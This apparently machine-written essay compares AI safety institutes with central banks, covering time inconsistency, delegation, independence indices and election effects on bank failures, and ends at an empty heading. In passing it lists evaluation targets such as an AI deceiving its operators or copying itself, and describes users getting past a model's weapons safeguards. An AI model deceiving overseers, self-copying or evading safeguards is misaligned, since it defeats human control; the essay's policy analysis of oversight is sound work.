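# Independence and mandate stability of AI safety institutes compared with central banks

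## Central banks, bank supervisors and AI safety institutes

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and sets its short-term interest rates. An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and studies their risks. Central banks have existed for more than three centuries, while the first AI safety institutes date from November 2023. Both rely on informal agreements with their counterparts abroad. Central banks and the agencies that supervise banks have maintained these agreements through about fifty years of elections. It is not yet clear whether AI safety institutes can do the same.

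### Monetary policy and bank supervision

Monetary policy is the control of the cost and quantity of money, usually to keep inflation low and steady. A central bank's main tool is setting the interest rates it pays on commercial banks' deposits and charges when they borrow from it. When it raises these rates, commercial banks charge more for mortgages and business loans, households and firms borrow and spend less, and prices rise more slowly, typically a year or two later. Central bank independence is the freedom to make these decisions without instruction from elected politicians, though it need not include the freedom to choose the goal. In Britain, the finance minister sets the inflation target and the Bank of England decides how to reach it.

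Bank supervision is the separate job of writing and enforcing safety rules for banks. The best-known rules concern capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors have to. A bank that has lent out $92 from depositors and $8 from shareholders can lose $8 on bad loans before depositors' money is at risk. Supervisors inspect the bank's books and set the minimum level of capital. They can order a bank that falls short to raise money, to stop paying dividends or, in the last resort, to close. Supervisory independence means that supervisors do not take instructions from politicians, and it is usually weaker than monetary independence.

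Bank supervision often belongs to an agency other than the central bank. In the United States, the Federal Reserve supervises some banks, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises those with a national charter, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises many of those with a state charter. The finance ministry oversees Germany's Federal Financial Supervisory Authority (BaFin), which shares bank supervision with the central bank, the Bundesbank. Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) belongs to the Cabinet Office and has a minister over it. Of these four supervisors outside the central banks, only the FDIC has no ministry or minister above it. Central bank independence usually refers to setting interest rates, and it does not automatically extend to bank supervisors.

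### The Basel Committee and soft law

These international agreements come from the Basel Committee, in which central banks and bank supervisors agree on international bank capital standards. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, founded it in 1974, according to the Bundesbank's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*. It has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. Several countries send both a central banker and a bank supervisor. Germany sends a Bundesbank board member and BaFin's head of banking supervision. Australia took places for its central bank governor and the chairman of its separate supervisor, APRA, when it joined, as the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Australia, Brazil, China, India, Korea, Mexico and Russia join Basel Committee*.

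Political scientists call an arrangement like this a transgovernmental network, in which specialised agencies of different states cooperate regularly without going through foreign ministries or treaties. Such networks produce soft law, agreed standards that no treaty or court makes binding. The Basel Committee states in its charter that it has no "formal supranational authority" and that its decisions have no legal force. It relies on its members' commitments, and the members use whatever authority they have at home to turn the standards into rules, as *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021), a law article, explains. A government could leave without breaching a treaty, so the arrangement's survival needs explaining.

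### How the AI institutes began

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Until then, companies had briefed officials on the possible risks of their newest models. At the summit, the participating companies committed to independent testing, a shift that *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) treats as a significant step towards transparency. The British government launched its institute on the second day. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presents it as the permanent form of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team that officials had spent the previous four months building.

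The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American institute the same week, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The department said it was acting at President Biden's direction and would work through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute would support the duties that Biden's executive order on AI had given the department a few days earlier. The announcement coincided with the Commerce Secretary's trip to Bletchley. Both institutes therefore began as projects of a sitting head of government and were timed for a diplomatic event.

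Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union followed within months. Mohanty and Bharadwaj discuss this spread as "the Bletchley effect". In May 2024 ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to link such bodies in an international network. Ministers have since renamed both founding institutes. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

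### What the institutes do, and what they cannot do

Their central activity is the evaluation: researchers give a model a set of tasks and record what it can and cannot do. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper, listed four things to look for:

- abilities that would help an attacker, for instance in cybercrime or in chemical and biological science;
- harms to society, such as manipulation, bias and damage to trust in institutions;
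- weaknesses in the safeguards that developers build around a model;
- signs that people could lose control of a system, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

The paper added two more functions, basic research on AI safety and an explicitly voluntary exchange of information between companies, governments and academics. The UK's AI Security Institute still works along these lines. It describes itself on its website as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and lists testing leading systems before public release first among its tasks. This pre-deployment testing is the most valuable thing an institute offers a government, because the institute can then warn of problems before a system is released rather than after.

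The US institute's current duties overlap with this but have a different emphasis. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among them evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and helping industry write voluntary standards. It also lists assessing adversaries' AI systems and representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That last duty makes the institute partly an advocate at international meetings.

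Neither institute can order a company to do anything. Under its founding paper, the British institute would not be a regulator, take responsibility for release decisions or certify any system as "safe". It gets access to models through voluntary agreements, which in April 2026 it had with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The American arrangement is also voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, which covers a House bill that would make AI reviews compulsory.

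*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a policy brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, groups Japan's institute with the two founders, the British and American institutes, because all three are technical government bodies with a clear remit for advanced AI safety and no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office is the exception, because it took on an institute's duties alongside its main job of enforcing the EU's AI Act. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, explains that the Office can demand information from developers and impose sanctions. These powers make it look more like a bank supervisor than like the other members of the network.

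### Where they sit

Most of the institutes sit inside a government department, under a minister's direction and budget. The Secretary of State established the British institute by executive decision (Digital Policy Alert, *Established AI Safety Institute*). The American institute also had no statute of its own when a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put it into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Centre for Future Generations, is the most convenient survey for several of the others, although most of the dates it gives are those of leaders' appointments.

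| Institute | Founded | Host | Legal form | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 2 November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Executive decision by the Secretary of State | UK government; Digital Policy Alert |
| US institute | November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Executive action; no statute of its own as of June 2026 | U.S. Department of Commerce; Roll Call |
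| Japan's AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Technical body within a public agency, without regulatory powers | Centre for Future Generations; IAPS |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | 2022; AI safety institute since 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Existing research centre with an added designation | Mohanty and Bharadwaj; Centre for Future Generations |
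| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission (DG Connect) | Commission office with legal powers under the AI Act | Mohanty and Bharadwaj; Centre for Future Generations |

Singapore's institute, unlike the others, is a university centre, which is further from ministers than a unit of a department is. But the Centre for Future Generations lists a state agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, as a parent body of the institute.

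### Independence and mandate stability

"Independent" has two meanings in this field. The British founding paper promised external evaluations "independent of commercial pressures", meaning independence from the companies. That is a real concern, and IAPS reports criticism that the first institutes' closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. Central banks, however, have independence from elected politicians. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) blurs the two meanings. It calls the US institute "an independent division of the Commerce Department" and, in the same sentence, mentions a request that the institute's officials report informally to a White House office.

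Political independence must also mean something more modest for an AI institute than for a central bank. A central bank's interest-rate decision takes effect even if the finance minister opposes it. AI institutes make no such decisions, so their independence consists of the freedom to choose which models to test, reach findings and publish them.

Mandate stability is the degree to which a body's assigned task stays the same when ministers or governments change. A body can have a stable mandate without being independent, or the reverse.

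The Bank of England had independence without a stable mandate. In 1997 a new government gave it control of interest rates, and within weeks announced that it would take away bank supervision, one of the Bank's two main jobs. The government moved supervision to a new Financial Services Authority in 1998, and a later government returned it to the Bank in 2013. Throughout those years the Bank set interest rates without instruction from ministers.

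NIST is the reverse case, with a stable task but no protection from elections. It began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, according to the Longterm Wiki, and still develops measurement standards. It has done this as an ordinary agency of the Commerce Department, with a director whom the president appoints. Probably few politicians had much to gain from redirecting it, which can let a task last a long time. On a smaller scale, the US institute's role may have survived its first change of name for the same reason. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described that role as "more or less the same" afterwards.

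### The claim to be tested

One explanation for the endurance of the Basel agreements is that central bankers are protected from changes of government. The agreements are soft law, which is not legally binding, so they last only as long as national officials keep honouring them. A newly elected government often has reasons to drop its predecessor's promises, but central bankers keep their posts and powers, so the people who made the promises in Basel are still there to carry them out. AI safety institutes lack this protection, so on this view their international commitments should last about as long as the governments that made them.

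There is some evidence that elections affect the stability of AI safety institutes. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations named elections and money as the two outside factors likely to shape the institutes' future, and noted that Congress controls NIST's funding. By November 2026 the US institute had no permanent director, the Associated Press reported. But the UK institute doesn't fit a simple version of this claim, because it was founded under a Conservative government and was still testing new models in October 2026, more than two years after Labour took over in July 2024.

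Central bank independence may not explain why countries keep to the Basel agreements. That independence mainly concerns interest rates, whereas the agreements concern bank supervision, and several of the agencies that carry them out, including BaFin and the OCC, sit under a finance ministry. If independence were the explanation, the more independent agencies should have kept their commitments more faithfully than the less independent ones.

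AI institutes also have different powers from bank supervisors, which could be mistaken for a difference in independence. A supervisor that agrees in Basel to demand more capital can order its own banks to comply, but an AI institute that agrees with its counterparts to test a model and share the results must first obtain the model. In a letter published in September 2026, the UK institute said that, as Anthropic had made clear, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. Protecting the institute from British ministers would not have given it access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that, according to reports that month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete.

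## Delegation as a way to keep promises across elections

The idea that officials keep promises better when politicians cannot instruct them comes from monetary economics. It grew out of the question of why a well-meaning government that understands the economy would break a promise it was right to make.

### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses a flood plain as one example of why people may doubt a government's promise. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there. A government could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees, and people who believed this would stay away. But once the houses stand, protecting them is the better policy. People can foresee this, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. The government could prevent this only with a law against building.

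Patents have the same structure. The promise of a temporary monopoly encourages people to invent things, but once an invention exists, the public gains if anyone may copy it. This is time inconsistency, where the best policy to promise in advance is no longer the best one to carry out once others have relied on the promise.

In these cases, people have already acted on their guess about the policy by the time the policymaker chooses it, so the policymaker has no reason to consider how that guess affected them. This happens even though nobody is lying or short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the whole future at every step.

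### The inflation model

Kydland and Prescott applied the idea to inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1981) developed it into a fuller theory in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*. Employers and workers agree on wages according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms earn, and firms hire more people. Only surprise inflation has this effect. In Barro and Gordon's account, the government would like the extra jobs because income taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment below its efficient level.

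A simplified version of their model measures society's loss, meaning how far things fall short of the ideal, as

L = π² + λ(a(π − πᵉ) − k)²

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation. Each point of surprise inflation adds *a* points of employment, and *k* is the extra employment the government wants. The weight λ is how much society minds missing the employment goal relative to inflation. In this example, λ = 0.5, *a* = 1 and *k* = 2.

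Suppose the government promises zero inflation and people believe it. If it keeps the promise, employment stays two points short of the goal and the loss is 0.5 × 2² = 2. If it breaks the promise and lets inflation reach 0.67, employment rises by 0.67 points and the loss falls to 1.33. People see this temptation, so they don't believe the promise. They instead expect inflation of π = λak = 1, the level at which the government no longer gains by exceeding their expectations. Inflation at that level surprises no one, so it adds no jobs, and the loss is 1 + 2 = 3.

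A government can't solve this problem through honesty alone. If people expect inflation of 1 and the government delivers 0, employment drops a point below normal and the loss is 4.5.

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. With a λ of 0.1, this central banker chooses inflation of 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2. Society still judges the result by its own λ of 0.5, so its loss is 0.04 + 2 = 2.04.

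| Who decides, and what people expect | Inflation | Extra employment | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps a promise that people believe | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Government breaks a promise that people believe | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Government whose promise nobody believes | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Delegate with λ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.04 |

Delegation gives society nearly all the benefit of a kept promise. People only have to know what the delegate wants and expect the government not to interfere; they don't have to trust the delegate's word.

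This problem exists without elections, but elections make it worse. Kydland and Prescott noted that a change of administration alters people's expectations immediately. In the example, a new government with a λ of 1 would produce inflation of 2, and anyone who signs a wage contract before a close vote has to allow for that. A delegate whose term outlasts the vote delivers inflation of 0.2 whoever wins. Elections also create a cruder temptation, which can be explained without a theory of expectations. Caputo (2024) points out in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that a president in control of the Federal Reserve might overheat the economy before every election to get good headlines.

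### What the delegate costs

Rogoff's delegate reacts too little to large shocks. Suppose that, after people have signed their wage contracts, a jump in oil prices threatens to cut employment by 6 points. The government in the example would let inflation rise by 2 points, which limits the fall in employment to 4. The delegate allows only about half a point of additional inflation, and employment falls by about 5.5. Society's loss is 28.3 under the delegate and 27 under the government. With a shock half as large, the loss is still smaller under the delegate, at 11.4 against 12. Rogoff concluded that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, because one who cared only about inflation would let the full shock fall on employment.

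The economists Debelle and Fischer found it puzzling that Germany's Bundesbank, with so much credibility, needed two big recessions, in the early 1980s and in 1993–94, to keep inflation low. In their view, the research did not establish that more independence is always better.

One remedy is an escape clause, which lets policymakers depart from the usual rule when a shock exceeds a certain size. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) partly blames the depth and length of the 2008 recession on central banks' slowness to use such an escape. Delegation also has a democratic drawback. In *The Unending Search for Monetary Salvation?*, Fischer (1995) observed that under a conservative central banker, the bank's preferences can prevail over society's. The arrangement is meant to allow this, which is also why people argue about when it is legitimate.

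### Sparing a bank before a vote

The Basel agreements concern bank supervision, so the argument must hold for supervision too. Money and Banking's primer *Time Consistency* uses prudential regulation (safety rules for banks) as one of its main examples, alongside monetary and tax policy. A government wants bankers to believe that it will close any bank that runs out of capital, because bankers who believe this take fewer risks. When a bank does run out, closing it immediately hurts employees, depositors and borrowers. Keeping it open for another six months does little harm that voters can see, although the bank's losses may grow. Bankers can foresee this leniency, as the builders on the flood plain foresee the levees.

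Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, found that governments tended to postpone closing failing banks until after an election. They used yearly data from 1994 to 2000 on the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging markets.

The pattern also appears outside emerging markets. Liu and Ngo (2014), in *Elections, political competition and bank failures*, found that American banks were about 45% less likely to fail in the year before a governor's election. The effect doubled where one party controlled the state government. Governors' elections follow a fixed calendar, so the health of the banks is unlikely to have determined the election dates.

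In *The politics of bank failures in Russia* (2022), Fungáčová, Karas and colleagues used monthly records for more than 1,400 banks, over 700 of which failed between 2002 and 2020. Banks were less likely to fail in the twelve months before a presidential election. But the drop was no larger for the banks whose collapse would have embarrassed the government most, although it should have been if politics were the reason. The researchers call their evidence mixed.

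In Russia, the central bank itself withdraws banks' licences, so moving supervision into a central bank evidently does not guarantee that supervision will be unaffected by the timing of elections. Russia's central bank may not be very independent in practice, though. Fungáčová and colleagues suggest that supervisors may go easy on banks before a vote out of concern for their own careers. If so, politics can influence supervisors even when nobody gives them instructions.

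These studies are good evidence that the temptation exists, but much weaker evidence that independence removes it, because none of the three compares independent supervisors with dependent ones. Not every delay is political, either. *Too Many to Fail?*, a later paper by Brown and Dinç, found that governments also spare failing banks when the whole banking system is weak, and patience may be good judgement then.

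### Does delegation only move the problem?

A government that can't be trusted to keep inflation low may not be trustworthy when it promises to leave the central bank alone, either. McCallum (1995) argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* that any commitment problem belongs to the central bank and the government together, so delegation merely relocates it. The worked example supports his argument. Once people have set wages expecting inflation of 0.2, the government can cut society's loss from 2.04 to 1.61 by overruling the delegate and choosing inflation of 0.73.

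Rogoff recalls that referees of his 1985 paper raised this objection, calling an independent central bank "merely a superficial veil" that a government could strip away whenever convenient. He answers that independence creates frictions and barriers, which may be enough. In the example, the government gains about 0.43 by overruling the delegate, so any barrier that imposes a larger loss on the government will protect the delegate. Repealing a statute also takes months and happens in public, so wage-setters would see it coming and raise their inflation expectations, leaving the government no surprise to exploit.

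This is a good reply for a central bank protected by statute, but a poor one for most AI safety institutes, which a minister can redirect with an announcement. Even strong legal protection can leave politicians some influence. In *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues used biographies, press coverage and expert opinion to study how governments choose central bank governors. They found that appointments became more politically motivated over the same decades in which countries were making their central banks more independent, and especially after major reforms meant to keep politicians out. Politicians who could no longer give the banks orders seem to have relied more on appointments to influence them.

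McCallum also objected to the model's assumption that central bankers give in to temptation. A central bank can respond to recessions and still keep average inflation low if it does not try to create surprise inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, had already shown how reputation might encourage such restraint, because a policymaker who deals with the public repeatedly has something to lose by fooling it. In their example, the outcome falls between the ideal rule and unrestrained discretion, and it is closer to discretion when the policymaker cares less about the future. A central banker with years left in office can be more patient than a government facing a difficult election in six months, so delegation may help even where reputation provides most of the restraint.

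### Who wants the promise kept

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, doubted that legal independence itself lowers inflation. Independence needs political defenders, and he argued that the most prominent were banks and other financial firms. Between 1950 and 1989, countries where the financial sector was effective in opposing inflation tended to have both more independent central banks and lower inflation. If he is right, a country that adopts the same law without such supporters may get no lasting fall in inflation. Palley (2019), in *Central Bank Independence*, argues more harshly that independence exists to entrench the interests that favour it.

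Rogoff's later account offers a reply based on timing. Many countries gave their central banks more independence, across much of Europe from the 1980s and around the world in the 1990s, and he argues that the dates when inflation fell in each country point to independence as the main cause. He accepts that cheap Chinese imports and computers helped. But timing can't settle the matter, since voters tired of inflation might have demanded both the reform and the lower inflation. The two accounts can also both be true. Political support might lead a country to create an independent central bank, and the statute might then protect the bank when that support is weak.

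### The equivalent temptation in AI testing

A body that only tests and reports can delay, soften or withhold a finding about a company that its government values, though it can't create a boom or spare a bank. For example, an institute might discover, two weeks before a leading domestic company releases a new model, that users can easily get past the model's safeguards against weapons advice. The government has promised impartial testing. Because they relied on that promise, the company spent money on safeguards and foreign governments skipped some tests of their own. But the finding now threatens the release, and perhaps the company's share price, so an official asks for another month of checks, or asks whether "serious weakness" could become "area for improvement".

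The analogy with inflation holds in one important respect: fooling people stops working once they expect it. Suppose two in every ten domestic models have a serious flaw and the institute finds both. If it reports honestly, readers can treat a clean report as evidence that a model is sound. If it clears all ten, anyone who knows it does this will assume that each model, including the eight sound ones, has a one-in-five chance of a serious flaw. The government loses the institute's warnings and reassures nobody, much as the government in the inflation model ends up with inflation and no extra jobs.

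The analogy fails for reputation, which constrains a testing body much less than it constrains a central bank. Statistical offices publish inflation figures every month, so the public soon learns when a central bank has missed its goal. If an institute finds a flaw in a model and withholds the finding, the public learns of it only if someone leaks it or the flaw causes an accident.

Softening a report can also help a company even when nobody is fooled. Inflation creates jobs only if people did not expect it, but a company that avoids a damaging official report may keep to its release date even if experts suspect the report was softened. The problem is therefore partly an ordinary conflict of interest, which a credible promise would not remove. Caputo describes a similar conflict at OpenAI in 2024. The chief executive appointed the safety advisory group that decided which risks to pass on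 to the company's leaders and board, and the board depended on that group for the information it would need to overrule him. An institute whose head owes the job to a minister, and whose reports reach that minister first, has much the same weakness.

An institute can also have good reasons to stay silent. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards before the developer has fixed it would help attackers, so a rule requiring immediate publication would be too rigid, like a central banker who ignores employment. The equivalent of Rogoff's delegate would be an institute head who cares more about warnings than the government does. Such a head might raise more false alarms. More seriously, companies that hand over their models voluntarily could stop doing so, a risk that central banks don't face when they raise interest rates.

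The pressure on an institute may not follow the electoral calendar, because few voters will notice a technical report on a model, whereas they do notice when their bank closes. Pressure is more likely to come around a product launch, a share sale or a trade negotiation, which can happen in any year of a government's term. A long fixed term would help an institute's head stay in office after a change of government, but it would give less protection against pressure in the week before a launch.

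## Measuring independence in law and in practice

Evidence can partly settle whether a long fixed term or a strong statute keeps politicians out of an agency's decisions. To study this in central banks, economists first had to express independence as a number. Most started with the banks' statutes, which are public.

### Scoring a statute

The standard method comes from Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*. They coded the charters of central banks in up to 72 countries, separately for four periods between 1950 and 1989. They put 16 questions to each charter and coded each answer from 0, for the least independence, to 1, for the most. The questions fall into four groups:

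- the head of the bank: the length of the term, who makes the appointment, the grounds for dismissal, and whether the head may hold another government post;
- policy formulation: who sets monetary policy, who wins when the bank and the government disagree, and whether the bank helps to draw up the government's budget;
- objectives: how much priority the law gives to stable prices;
- limits on lending to the government: whether the bank may lend, how much, to whom and on what terms.

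The lending rules matter because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with new money, which pushes up prices.

In the 1980s the Governor of the Bank of England had a five-year term, which earns 0.50 (a term of more than eight years would earn 1). One or two members of the government chose the governor, which earns 0. They could dismiss the governor only for reasons unrelated to policy, which earns 0.83, and the governor could hold no other government post, which earns 1. The score for the head is the average of the four:

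(0.50 + 0 + 0.83 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.58

The chair of the Federal Reserve scored lower, at 0.44. The term was only four years, which scored 0.25, and Cukierman and colleagues read the law as letting the executive dismiss the chair unconditionally, which scored 0. They gave the appointment 0.50, the score for a choice by the legislature, presumably because the Senate has to confirm the chair. The ban on holding other posts scored 1, as in Britain.

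To get a total for the whole bank, they weighted the groups. Their codes for the 1980s produce these scores:

| Group | Weight | Bank of England | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the bank | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Policy formulation | 0.15 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Objectives | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Limits on lending to the government | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

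The governor of the Bank of England had more job security than the chair of the Federal Reserve, but this did little to make the Bank independent because it had no say over monetary policy. In 1997 the government gave the Bank control of interest rates, a change that falls under policy formulation, where the Bank had previously scored 0.

About nine-tenths of the gap between the two totals comes from the lending rules. Cukierman and colleagues chose the weights by judgement, though they got similar results when they weighted the variables equally. AI safety institutes don't lend money, so only parts of the index could carry over to them.

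The objectives group measures how narrow a bank's legal goals are, not how free it is from politicians. A bank whose only legal goal is stable prices scores higher than one that must also pursue full employment, even if ministers leave both alone. Cukierman and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the item to the "conservative" preferences of Rogoff's central banker. A high total can therefore mean that a bank has a narrow task, that ministers can't interfere with the bank, or both.

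### Reforms and reversals

Garriga (2025), in *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World*, applied the same questions to 192 countries from 1970 to 2023 and found 426 legal reforms that affected independence. Of these, 345 raised a bank's total score and 74 lowered it. More reforms took place in the 1990s (142) than in any other decade, mostly in newly independent or democratising countries.

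Reversals have become more common. Of the 174 reforms since 2000, 42 (24%) lowered the total score. Her figures for the previous three decades work out at 32 out of 252, or 13%. Belarus, Ecuador, Turkmenistan and Venezuela were among the countries that cut independence significantly, while Croatia, Morocco and Pakistan were among those that increased it.

Since 2000, governments have generally tightened the limits on central bank lending, given central banks more say over policy and put more emphasis on stable prices. On average, they haven't improved the protections for governors, and in Latin America and the Caribbean those protections have weakened.

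Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, gives a more optimistic account. His index has 42 questions and also covers a bank's finances and its duties to report and disclose. He counted 370 reforms in 155 countries between 1923 and 2023 and found that the movement towards independence continued even after the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. In their 2026 survey *Central Bank Independence: An Update*, Eijffinger and de Haan cite his figures for the years after 2016, when 35 reforms raised independence and 7 lowered it.

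The two datasets differ less than that contrast suggests. One in six recent reforms in Romelli's dataset was a reversal, compared with one in four since 2000 in Garriga's, but the periods are not the same. Garriga's dataset also covers more countries, and those missing from the other datasets tend to be more authoritarian and to have less independent central banks, which may explain part of the difference. Both datasets support the view that independence has spread widely and that governments can still take it back.

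Romelli's *Reforms in central bank design* also examines why countries reform. Reforms were more likely where a country had already started reforming, its neighbours had more independent banks, or outsiders were pressing for change. Domestic politics and crises made little difference. This suggests that many governments were following an international norm rather than responding to a temptation they had noticed in themselves. A statute adopted for that reason may lack the domestic supporters that Posen thought independence needs.

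Legal independence is still not universal among central banks. Garriga found that Japan, India and Australia did not have legally independent central banks at the end of 2023. All three countries belong to the Basel Committee, so a country evidently doesn't need a legally independent central bank to take part in the committee's agreements.

### Law and practice

Statutes don't reliably show how much influence politicians have in practice. In Argentina the law gave the central bank's governor a four-year term, but by custom the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989 governors lasted about a year on average. Yet Argentina's score for legal independence in the 1980s was 0.40, well above Britain's.

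Cukierman and colleagues give two reasons for gaps between legal and actual independence. Legislators cannot foresee every dispute between a bank and a government, so custom and political strength settle the rest. Governments also sometimes disregard even clear provisions. In the researchers' data, the governor's legal term and the time period together explained only about 7% of the variation in how often governors changed.

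"Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes" uses the turnover rate, the average number of changes of governor per year, as a sign of independence in practice. A rate of 0.25 means a new governor every four years. The paper assumes that independence declines seriously above a threshold somewhere between 0.20 and 0.25, because in most countries elections are at least four years apart. Above that range, governors typically leave before the government's term is over, so ministers can often pick someone who will do as they wish. A governor who expects to leave soon also has little reason to begin a policy that takes years to work. No industrial country had an average above 0.20 for 1950–89, but more than half of the developing countries did, and Argentina reached 0.93.

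Low turnover is harder to interpret, because ministers have no reason to replace a governor who does what they want. West Germany and Britain both averaged one change of governor per decade, a turnover rate of 0.10. But West Germany's score for legal independence in the 1980s was the highest of any country, at 0.69, while Britain's was far lower, at 0.27. Iceland changed governor once in 29 years and had the highest inflation of any industrial country in the study.

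Turnover can also be high because governors retire, fall ill or take better jobs, and a simple count does not separate these departures from dismissals. Cukierman and colleagues point out that departures at or shortly after a change of government would be stronger evidence of political control, but they left that test for later work.

Monetary policy specialists at central banks also completed a questionnaire, which yielded usable answers for 23 countries. One question was about who prevailed when the bank and the government disagreed. According to the answers, the bank had clearly won in some cases in West Germany, while the government had always won in Britain, a difference that turnover rates miss. But the answers are subjective, and the respondents had a stake in the institutions they were describing.

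These measures aren't interchangeable. Across all the countries, the correlation between legal scores and turnover was roughly zero, so a country that ranks high on one may rank high or low on the other. Legal datasets such as Garriga's and Romelli's also miss governments that exert influence through appointments without changing the statute. Ioannidou and colleagues found that many governments do this.

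### Independence and inflation

The best-known evidence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, and their growth and unemployment were no worse. But 16 countries is a small sample, and a simple comparison can't separate the effect of central bank independence from other differences between countries such as West Germany and Italy.

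Cukierman and colleagues had data on more countries and could compare their measures with each other. In industrial countries, higher legal scores went with lower inflation. A score like West Germany's (0.69) rather than Belgium's (0.17) corresponded to inflation of about 4.5% rather than 8%. In developing countries, the legal score did not predict inflation, but the turnover of central bank governors did. A new governor every 17 months rather than every five years corresponded to inflation of about 30% rather than 10%. They suggest that legal independence matters more in industrial countries because governments there are more likely to obey the law.

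In industrial countries, the legal limits on central bank lending accounted for the whole result. The rules on the governor's appointment and dismissal, on who makes policy and on the bank's objectives had no significant additional effect. This makes central bank independence harder to copy elsewhere, because the only part of the law with a measurable effect is specific to central banking. Rules on tenure may still matter, but they may vary too little among rich countries, or overlap too much with other protections, for their effect to be measurable.

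Campillo and Miron challenged the link between central bank independence and low inflation in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997). Using data from 62 countries for 1973 to 1994, they found that independence explained little of the variation in inflation after accounting for other possible causes, including political instability, public debt and openness to trade.

Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled the results of 59 of these conflicting studies in a meta-regression, a method that uses differences between studies to explain why their results differ. They found significant publication bias, meaning that studies with a clear result were more likely to be published. A genuine link between independence and inflation remained after they corrected for this bias. Another version of their abstract is more cautious. It reports the link for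 the rich countries of the OECD, says it is sensitive to the choice of index and period, and notes that the simplest two-variable comparisons omit relevant causes. The published abstract, by contrast, says the choice of index does not explain the differences between studies. Iwasaki and Uegaki (2015), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies*, pooled 282 estimates and also found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, both in the former communist countries and elsewhere.

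The link is therefore probably real, but its cause is less certain. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* notes that a desire for economic stability may lead a country to make its central bank independent, which is similar to Posen's argument. Japan and South Korea had low inflation in the 1980s even though their central banks followed the government's lead. Cukierman and colleagues attribute this to governments that wanted stable prices themselves.

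Turnover has a similar problem, because governors can lose their jobs over inflation. To see which came first, Cukierman and colleagues compared each period with the one before. High turnover predicted higher inflation in the next period, and high inflation predicted higher turnover. They describe this as a vicious circle, in which inflation damages the bank's standing and the weakened bank then permits more inflation. The order of events makes it less likely that inflation alone explains the link, but a long political crisis could still cause both.

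Results can also depend on which countries are in the sample. Garriga found that higher independence was associated with lower inflation in every sample she tried. Its association with unemployment was strong across all her countries, but statistically indistinguishable from zero when she restricted the data to the countries and years in either of two earlier datasets. She presents these figures as a check on data coverage, not as estimates of the effects of independence.

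### Independence and sound banks

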